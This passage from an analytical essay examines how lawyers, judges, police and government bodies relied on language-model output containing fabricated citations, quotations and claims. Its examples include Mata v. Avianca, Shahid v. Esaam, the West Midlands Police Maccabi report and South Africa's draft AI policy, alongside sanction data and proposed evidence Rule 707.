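The specialists in the Anthropic study repeated the agent's arguments as their own. A lawyer does something similar when she signs a brief that a language model wrote, but her brief then goes to a judge and to an opponent who gains by finding fault with it. An invented precedent can affect a ruling only if someone files it and a judge accepts it. Lawyers and litigants have filed such material in more than two thousand known cases. Far fewer known rulings have relied on it, and in several of those the judge trusted a lawyer's draft.

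### From one case to 2,184

In 2023, two New York lawyers opposing the airline Avianca's motion to dismiss an injury claim filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of decisions involving AI fabrications, records that when challenged, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. That June, Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, as much for defending the citations as for the original error.

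Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded its full text and added links to the cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer checking those databases to see whether the case was real could have found the invented opinion there.

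Charlotin's list has grown quickly since. It contained 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025). The latest figure comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data and downloaded the list in October 2026.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | about 3 |
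| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

The total has kept rising during 2026, at a fairly steady pace. That pace is only a rough guide to how often courts find these errors, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he comes across them. Among American cases that involved a lawyer, Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

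Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and he includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An entry may record a fine, a warning or just a remark. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. Even counts of the cases in which a court noticed the problem vary by source. In early June 2026 he listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried the databases' own warnings about unverified citations.

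Calculating an error rate from any of these counts requires knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted briefs as before and courts noticed fake citations in five times as many of them, the recorded failures per brief would have halved. Judges and opposing parties have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count even if lawyers behave no worse. Researchers could get a proper rate by checking every citation in a random sample of court filings.

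### Lawyers and people without one

Of the 1,492 American cases on the list in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A year earlier, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reported 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. The split stayed at roughly 60 to 40 while the total grew more than fivefold. In Britain, *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, by the barrister Matthew Lee, counted at least 38 decisions, 21 involving people without a lawyer and 10 involving lawyers.

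Someone who can't afford a lawyer may never have heard of *Mata v. Avianca* and may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers are trained to check citations and have a professional duty to do so, yet they account for a large share of the fabricated-citation cases. This suggests that knowing how to check isn't enough to make people do it, much as expertise gave the evaluators at MIT Solve little protection.

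Most lawyers caught citing fabricated cases work in small offices. Pfefferkorn traced 129 firms and government offices in her 114 cases and found that half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of up to 25 lawyers. This is partly because such practices dominate the American legal profession. Larger firms may also have staff who catch false citations before filing, in which case their lawyers might rely on AI just as heavily without appearing in the data.

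In most cases nobody knows which AI tool the lawyer used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

These specialist products usually retrieve real legal documents and have a language model write an answer from them, which should reduce fabrication. According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that the products still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Pfefferkorn lists the products tested as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Suppliers have released new versions since the tests, so a lawyer can't assume that her current tool is equally unreliable or any better.

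Older general-purpose models did much worse in a different test. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia Court of Appeals ruling, Watkins (2025) cites a Stanford study in which GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 hallucinated at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's core ruling. A lawyer who moved from one of those models to a specialist tool would probably have seen fewer errors, and might reasonably have checked less. But even a 17% error rate is more than five times the rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the invented office. If her costs were similar, a lawyer who filed the answers unchecked must have overestimated the tool, expected nobody to notice, or let her client bear the loss.

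The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) uses Charlotin's database to suggest that specialist tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. They may well be, but the database can't establish this, because ChatGPT would appear in it more often if more people used it, even if every tool had the same error rate.

### What appeal courts demand of lawyers

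Two federal appeal courts set out their approach in detail in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, after the court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The appeal was about sanctions against another lawyer at the same firm. The brief claimed that an earlier decision had reversed such a sanction when that decision had upheld one.

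The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and could not find the quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had checked none of it. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

The lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) was candid and had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. He was defending a client at public expense. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and he then spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that every source cited was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources. The brief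 also said that one decision had overturned a sentencing increase like the client's, when that decision had upheld it.

He admitted all this promptly. The court still took him off the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

Both courts hold lawyers responsible whichever tool they use. The Sixth Circuit added that this applies even to tools from trusted suppliers, so a supplier's reputation does not justify deferring to its tools. Other courts have been more forgiving. Charlotin lists a California case from January 2026 in which an invented citation came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge declined to impose sanctions because the error was inadvertent and relying on Bloomberg was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

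The money involved is usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000, and some of those figures include the other side's legal fees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that checking a brief takes an hour of billable time worth $300, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented citation, and courts notice half of those and fine the lawyer $3,000 each time. Her expected fine for not checking is $150, half the cost of the check. She also risks her reputation and perhaps her licence, but fines of this size give her little reason to check if she already believes the tool is nearly always right.

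### When the false citation reaches a ruling

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. They explained what had happened in letters that October, after Senator Chuck Grassley questioned them.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that a ruling in a securities case by Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, contained quotations that did not exist. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter 22 days after the ruling. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the ruling. He had already banned AI for legal research and drafting, but only by word of mouth. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his review of draft opinions.

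Henry Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The order misquoted state law and mentioned people who had nothing to do with the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites.

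Both judges say the order was an early draft, posted by mistake before the usual review. If so, their staff relied on the model, and the errors got out because nobody ran the normal checks, as with parts of the West Midlands police report. But this is the judges' own account, and neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft was issued. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley objected that a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

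Wingate's requirement to print every cited case looks stronger than Neals's ban. It exposes invented cases whatever their source, while a ban works only if people obey it, and Neals's intern had already broken an earlier one.

In other cases the false material came from a lawyer. American trial judges often ask one side to draft the order they will sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead. The trial court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both earlier and appears to have drafted the order.

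The wife pointed this out on appeal. The same lawyer replied with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including an invented one supporting a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could.

Unusually, the fake cases in *Shahid* may have helped the wife. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that she had overcome this presumption by showing that both cited cases were fictitious. The presumption favoured an institution, like the one that protected Horizon's figures, but she could rebut it by looking up two cases. Rebutting it would have been harder if the order had misread two real cases.

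The problem soon recurred in Georgia's courts, when a trial court denied a new trial to a woman convicted of murder in an order that a prosecutor had drafted with AI. Nine of the order's citations did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for, according to the Georgia Supreme Court (2026). The chief justice confronted the prosecutor about them during the appeal hearing in March, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. In May the Supreme Court set the order aside and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The order had by then stood for almost eight months.

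A month later the state's Court of Appeals criticised another trial judge for signing an order that cited at least one invented case. This time the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judges reminding lawyers and lower courts of their duties "yet again".

In these Georgia cases, the judge signed a document from a lawyer, as judges did long before language models existed, so none of this shows that judges trust AI. The practice worked tolerably well while lawyers seldom invented precedents. But a lawyer can now unknowingly pass on precedents that a model invented, and the judge then signs the model's output.

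### The dog that two lawyers and a court got wrong

A California dispute over a dog called Kyra shows how every check on fabricated citations can fail. Joan Torres Campos wanted to share custody of the dog with his former partner, Leslie Munoz, whose cousin represented her for free. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes what happened to two precedents that the cousin relied on. One of them, *Marriage of Twigg*, did not exist, and the other shared its name with a real case about a different subject.

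Munoz had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article that a friend sent her. Torres's side filed a reply that did not mention that the case was fictional. The court ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included both cases in the order, and the court approved it. Torres's side did not say that the cases were invented until after he had appealed.

The cousin called this accusation baseless and supplied a date and further references for *Twigg*, all of them false. She later admitted that *Twigg* did not exist and that she might have obtained some of the false information from AI tools. She had assumed the citations were sound because they were in the court's official record, but they were there only because she and her client had put them forward and nobody had looked them up.

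The appeal court held that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses her discretion, as AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains. But the court left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected in time. It fined the cousin $5,000. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces an amendment in which the judges added that courts should verify the citations in orders that lawyers draft for them, even if the courts themselves use no AI.

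Nobody established whether a model or a person invented *Twigg*. Either way, the opponent, whom an adversarial system relies on to catch errors, did not catch this one in time, and a procedural rule then protected the result.

### Whether warnings work

Cases have risen after three years of fines and publicity, which suggests that warnings don't stop lawyers from overrelying on AI. The strongest evidence comes from lawyers who were warned about their own work. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk caught invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times.

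The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a lawyer at one of the largest American firms who lost a motion after the court questioned her citations. Her request for reconsideration contained even more false citations. In a New York case, a lawyer kept filing false citations despite several warnings, including in his response to an order about them. The judge ended the case by entering judgment against his client. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one such case each, including one with four in 30 days.

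These lawyers knew that AI could invent cases, so ignorance can't explain what they did. The experiments explain it better, since people who doubted AI in general often still accepted the answer in front of them. At that moment, a deadline and a finished draft probably influence a lawyer more than a ruling against somebody else.

But such people are the ones who end up in the record. A lawyer who read about *Mata v. Avianca* and has checked every citation since will never appear in Charlotin's database, so it can't be used to estimate how many lawyers heeded the warnings. New cases kept a steady pace in 2026, but lawyers may still have become more careful if they were also using AI more. The record shows that publicity and modest fines have not ended the problem, but not whether an average AI-assisted brief is now more or less likely to contain a false citation than in 2023.

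### Opponents and cheap checks

A more hopeful reading is that courts limit the damage because opposing parties look for mistakes. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge whom Lee quotes, thought the risk of injustice was real but added that "at least such problems can be spotted". Opponents exposed the false material in *Mata*, *Shahid*, and both federal judges' orders. Wingate's order lasted three days, while postmasters disputed Horizon's figures for most of two decades before the High Court vindicated them.

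The adversarial system can't fully explain that difference, because the Post Office's prosecutions were adversarial too. An opponent helps when checking is easy enough for the opponent to do. Seema Misra's side had every reason to attack the figures but couldn't get the data it needed. Anyone who doubts a citation can search for it on the free websites that the judges used in *Fletcher*. No legal rule presumed that the citation was right, either.

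Judges often check citations themselves, and they found the errors in *Fletcher*, *Farris* and the Louisiana case. Catching errors therefore depends less on a diligent opponent, but the checking takes time that the court would otherwise spend on other cases.

Checking a citation is easy, but someone has to do it. When neither side has a lawyer, or one side has not turned up, a false citation may reach the judge unchallenged. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. The database therefore shows how quickly people found the known errors, but not how many rulings still rely on authorities that nobody has looked up.

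A false citation doesn't always change the result of a case. Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers win despite hallucinated citations because they were right about the law. In such cases, the worst damage is to the lawyer's credibility.

### Errors that take longer to find

The easiest thing to check in a brief is whether a cited case exists. To find a false quotation, someone has to open the case and search for the words. A misstated ruling takes longer to find, because the reader has to understand what the court decided and why.

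Elrod says the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The briefs in *Fletcher* and *Farris* both fit that description. But when the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors, it found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

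Those shares cover only the errors people caught, and people catch easy-to-spot errors more often. Suppose, for illustration, that courts and opposing parties notice 90% of invented cases but only 30% of misrepresented ones. The recorded figures would then imply about three misrepresentations for every two inventions, even though the count includes more inventions. Any large gap in the same direction would also raise the estimated share of misrepresentations.

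*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) involved a subtler error. A government lawyer cited a real decision for the rule that a court reviewing an agency's action may look only at the records the agency had when it acted. He misquoted the decision, although it contains similar language. In the same passage, the court added that courts have generally been willing to look beyond those records when judging an environmental review. Someone who checked the citation quickly would find a real case and language close to the quotation, but would miss the exception unless they read on.

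Software may make some of these checks easier. Charlotin built a citation checker that found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in a brief from a Kansas case. The court had not determined whether the brief contained any. Charlotin offers the tool to others, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the case suggests that courts miss some of these errors. Neals and Wingate also use citation checkers that contain AI, and both say their clerks verify the results.

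Omissions are even harder to catch. A brief can quote three real cases accurately and leave out a fourth that points the other way. Every citation would pass every check in this section, and a reader would notice the gap only by knowing the fourth case or looking for it. A well-paid opponent would look, but an official who reads a model's summary of a claimant's file usually has no opponent to search for what it left out.

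## Language models in public administration

Most of what public bodies write is never read by an opponent with a reason to find fault with it. They now use language models to write and summarise some of this material.

### What the official counts measure

American federal agencies must report how they use AI, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Common uses included summarising text and running chatbots. Microsoft's products appeared most often, and 102 uses ran on a version of Copilot, the assistant that produced the West Ham match.

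That total covers every kind of AI, including software for small satellites. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, separately counts generative AI at 11 agencies, including language models and systems that produce images or other content. Those agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, an increase from about 6% to a quarter of all their reported AI uses.

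The growth of the overall total is less certain. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Both give about 3,600 uses for 2025, so they must start from different totals for 2024, 1,757 for Government Executive and roughly 2,130 for Brookings. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the growth. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in operation.

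None of these figures measures how often the output is wrong or how often staff check it. Agencies were supposed to provide information about testing, monitoring and appeals for the 445 uses they classed as "high-impact". Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, but people outside the agency can't tell whether it did.

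The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024 and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on the users' own estimates. That figure doesn't distinguish time saved by drafting faster from time saved by checking less.

### The police report and the invented match

West Midlands Police at first planned for Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters to attend the match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. On 1 October the force held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After that meeting and reading official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind about the away fans attending. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer who attended told inspectors that he had turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the originals.

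The force went on to make many false claims about Amsterdam. In his January 2026 letter, Cooke linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, describes confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The table shows what the police gave the safety panel before and after the panel advised the ban.

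| Date in 2025 | What the police provided | What inspectors and MPs found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | Largely accurate, apart from a claim about how many Palestinian flags people burned |
| 10 October | Letter justifying a ban | Inaccurate and unbalanced, with some material from an AI search |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, after which the panel advised the ban | No repeat of the letter's inaccuracies |
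| 24 October | Written report | More inaccuracies, including the West Ham match and other claims from AI |

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot. Others in the force knew by his second appearance. The MPs criticised his lack of curiosity, since they had already asked him about AI in December.

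A chief constable defended the report without knowing that some of it came from AI, so he was deferring to his own staff. A postmaster knew that the figures came from Horizon, and therefore knew what to doubt. But once somebody pastes a language model's text into a report, readers may not know where it came from. A reader who is wary of AI then has no reason to apply that caution, and doesn't see any warning on the chatbot's own screen.

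Guildford retired in January. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that his temporary replacement, Scott Green, switched off Copilot across the force until the force had guidelines and better oversight. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced an investigation into the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The allegations against the others concern matters such as oversight, accuracy and balance, which would arise whatever tool the staff had used. An investigation does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

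The inspectorate has since recommended that chief constables apply robust quality checks to any intelligence prepared with AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it also wants new guidance telling members of safety panels to declare where they have used AI. A declaration would restore the label that the West Midlands report lost, if the person compiling the final document knows where each part came from.

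### Whether AI changed the decision

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first reached the panel eight days later. It was also a poor argument for a ban, because the sentence Cooke quotes says only that Maccabi had played West Ham in November 2023 and mentions no trouble.

The match may still have mattered a little, because although the panel had first advised the ban on 16 October, its chair said that it would use the 24 October report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The ban stayed in place. This may be why the IOPC says that report underpinned the decision.

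The AI material in the 10 October letter is more likely to have influenced the original decision. The panel received the letter six days before advising the ban. It concerned events in Amsterdam, which MPs describe as the "tipping point" for the police. According to the letter, people had been "thrown into the river" and the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee attributes some of the letter's questionable information to an AI search, but does not say exactly which parts. The police did not repeat the inaccuracies on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

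However, the force already preferred a ban when it wrote the letter. The panel's chair had asked on 9 October for a "slightly more clear rationale" for that preference. The minutes of the 7 October meeting contain the phrase "in absence of intelligence, based on conversations, my professional judgement", which West Midlands Police (2026) later sought to clarify in a letter to the committee. This suggests the force reached its conclusion before it wrote its case. That inference would be weaker if officers had consulted Copilot before they settled on a ban.

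The police also had real grounds for concern. In early September they received high-confidence intelligence about tension in the area, including calls for some local people to "arm themselves". The force would probably have recommended a ban without Copilot, but the AI material made its case look better supported than it was.

The panel would probably have accepted that recommendation too. The MPs found that the panel agreed to the ban on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. They understood why it was reluctant to second-guess a partner organisation, but the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. This was institutional deference to the police, and a human analyst's mistake would have gone unchallenged just as easily.

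### Confirmation bias as a rival explanation

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and accept information that fits what one already believes. Cooke concluded that it had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters, and the committee agreed. An officer with automation bias would also have believed Copilot if it had described the supporters as peaceful, whereas one with confirmation bias would have doubted that answer and searched again.

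The errors in the 24 October report fit confirmation bias better. Cooke lists eight, and all except the West Ham match made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the Maccabi supporters look more dangerous. The report accused the supporters of throwing innocent people into the river, but the Dutch police had described one Maccabi supporter ending up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption".

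If each of the seven errors had been equally likely to favour or harm the supporters, all seven would have harmed them only once in 128 times. The real chance is higher because the errors were related, and a writer who believes one exaggerated account will probably believe the next. But that is how confirmation bias works, and random carelessness would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided list.

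As far as anyone has shown, at least some of the exaggeration had nothing to do with AI. Turning off Copilot would have removed one source of convenient claims, but it would not have stopped an officer from overstating what the Dutch police told him or ended the habit of accepting such claims.

A chatbot can also make confirmation bias worse in a way that simple software cannot. Its answer depends on the question, whereas Horizon showed the same shortfall to an investigator whether or not he suspected theft. If an officer asks a chatbot for examples of violence by a club's supporters, he will probably get some, and they may be false. The answer then looks like independent support for his suspicion, even though that suspicion determined what he asked for. Fluency adds to the problem because the model can return a paragraph that is ready to go into the report.

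*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested both explanations. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence conflicted with that prediction. To detect automation bias, the researchers tested whether people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. They found no sign of this among 605 participants in the first experiment, 904 in the second or 1,345 civil servants in the third.

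The second experiment also showed that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, with no significant difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It resembles what Cooke found in Birmingham, where officers accepted unfavourable claims about Maccabi's supporters from several sources.

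But the civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also be less prone to the effect in general, or the second experiment may have overstated it. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from people who were not recruited as officials.

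The test for automation bias compared an algorithm with a human expert, so it measured only whether people defer more to the algorithm. Someone who accepted almost anything from either source would show no automation bias on this test, but could still rely too much on both. The advice was also a prediction with no supporting argument, so it was more like the Dutch tax authority's risk score than a chatbot's answer.

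A version for language models would need to let officials write their own questions. Researchers could give half the officials a file that arouses suspicion and half a neutral one, then compare the questions they ask, the answers they get and the claims they check. If the suspicious group asked more slanted questions and checked the answers less, the chatbot would be strengthening an existing bias.

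### False references in government documents

On 25 March 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI that contained false references. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had written it, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then checked the bibliography and found that at least six of the 67 academic references were to articles that did not exist, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The references named real journals and followed the usual format, but editors at three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles.

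The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 or 27 April (reports differ), just over two weeks after it was published. The African Mirror's *SA Cabinet minister shamed, forced to withdraw AI drafted policy document* (2026) describes the policy as written by AI, but the statement it quotes from Malatsi does not say that. He said the department had confirmed the fictitious sources, and that the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. AI may have written only the reference list, or much more of the document.

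Cabinet ministers don't normally look up footnotes, and nobody seems to have told these ministers that any of the footnotes came from AI. Like the Georgia judges who signed orders drafted by lawyers, they relied on the people who had prepared the document. The failure came earlier, when nobody in the department checked the references.

That check could have been quick. Six of the 67 references were false, so someone who looked up five at random would have had a 38% chance of finding at least one of them. Looking up 20 would have raised the chance to 89% and taken an hour, at three minutes each. The department evidently did not require even this check before sending the document to cabinet.

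Other public bodies have made similar mistakes. According to Rest of World, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources invented by AI. German researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. ENISA later corrected some links in a revised version, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* in Tech Policy Press.

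The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Academics alleged that the report contained fake references and quotations. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list, published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. A Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also contained fake citations. The provincial government then changed its contract terms to require suppliers to disclose any intended use of AI.

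A White House report on children's health, released in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist and misinterpreted some real ones. The Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's models, in dozens of the report's footnotes. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared a few hours later. Replacing the false references would not by itself correct the misinterpretations of real studies.

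Documents with few readers may keep their errors for longer. A World Bank report on obesity in South Asia, published in March 2025, stayed online until journalists asked about its references. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes how a researcher in Pakistan became suspicious after a colleague recognized dubious publications among the report's references. The site checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. People had downloaded the report only 133 times. Nobody has confirmed that AI invented the references, although language models often produce errors of this kind.

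About 9% of the references in South Africa's draft were false, as were 9% of the World Bank's academic references and 5% of the references in the ENISA report, if every incorrect footnote counts. People examined these documents closely because something had made them suspicious, so the error rates are not typical. A study reported by The Next Web found at least one possibly hallucinated citation in 2.6% of academic papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024. A similar scan of government reports would show how common the problem is there and whether it is growing.

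### Why these errors came to light quickly

Journalists, academics and other outside readers exposed most of these errors. The documents were public, and their references were as easy to look up as citations in a court brief.

The institutions also had less reason to resist than the Post Office did. Withdrawing a draft policy embarrassed a minister, but it did not overturn convictions or create a debt to thousands of people. The West Midlands case, where the force had a controversial decision to defend, took longer to resolve. Guildford admitted the use of Copilot 80 days after the panel received the written report, and only after inspectors had interviewed his staff. That was still quick compared with Horizon, but the difference between the two AI cases suggests that the speed of correction depends partly on what an institution would lose by admitting the error. It also depends on the kind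 of error, since an omission is as hard to spot in a government report as in a court brief.

### Decisions about individuals

None of these documents was a decision on one person's benefit claim or visa application. A wrong decision of that kind would go out in a private letter, which journalists could not download and check. The recipient may not know that a language model summarised her file or drafted the reasons. The number of published cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

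The American inventory shows that agencies use AI close to such decisions, although not all the systems are language models. According to Brookings, 17 of the uses reported by the Social Security Administration, just over half of its total, support public services and benefits processing. At the Department of Homeland Security, 86 uses support law enforcement. Government Executive reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs lists summarising clinical data among its high-impact uses.

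The definition of "high-impact" also allows a model to influence a decision without extra safeguards. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the test became whether the output was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including a system that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of these, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

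That reason is weaker than it looks when the AI controls what an official reads. For example, a model might condense a 60-page disability file into one page and leave out a specialist's letter that supports the claim. If a caseworker then reads the page and refuses the claim, the agency could say that the summary was not the principal basis for the decision, because she made it herself. But she never saw the evidence that would have changed her mind, and her refusal notice would give her own honest reasons without revealing the omission.

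Brookings argues that such decisions may be harder to audit than those made with older software. An administrator can trace a database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion may be harder to explain or reproduce. This matters to an auditor, but the claimant's position depends more on what the agency shows her. Engineers could in principle trace Horizon's errors too, and that did not help a postmaster who had no access to the records. A claimant who receives the model's summary can compare it with her own papers and point to the missing letter, and in that respect she is better off than someone facing an unexplained shortfall. If the agency doesn't disclose or keep the summary, she can challenge only the caseworker's reasons and may never find out why the letter was missing.

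Errors like this would also be hard to recognise as a pattern. Suppose a model leaves out decisive evidence in 1% of 200,000 files and caseworkers refuse all 2,000 of those claims. If one claimant in 20 appeals, 100 cases reach a tribunal, mixed in with appeals about everything else, and each looks like a caseworker's oversight. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to everyone, so lawyers who exposed it in one case could use the same argument in all the others. A language model may leave out a medical letter in one file and a payslip in the next, so each claimant would have to prove the error separately.

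## Rules on the standing of AI output

Postmasters lost their cases largely because the law and their contracts favoured the software when a figure was disputed. Legislators and courts are now deciding who has to prove what when the output comes from AI. Their rules show how much authority institutions formally grant that output, which may differ from how much it gets in practice, since a caseworker required to check a model's summary may not check it.

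### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already have a test for expert evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it applies them reliably to the facts of the case

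An expert who relies on AI has to pass the same test, but a party may be able to avoid it by not calling an expert. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition search and report the match without knowing how the system works, and it isn't clear that Rule 702 would apply. In an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In civil cases, a party offering an AI estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

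The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply the four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft. The table compares both versions with the presumption that helped convict postmasters.

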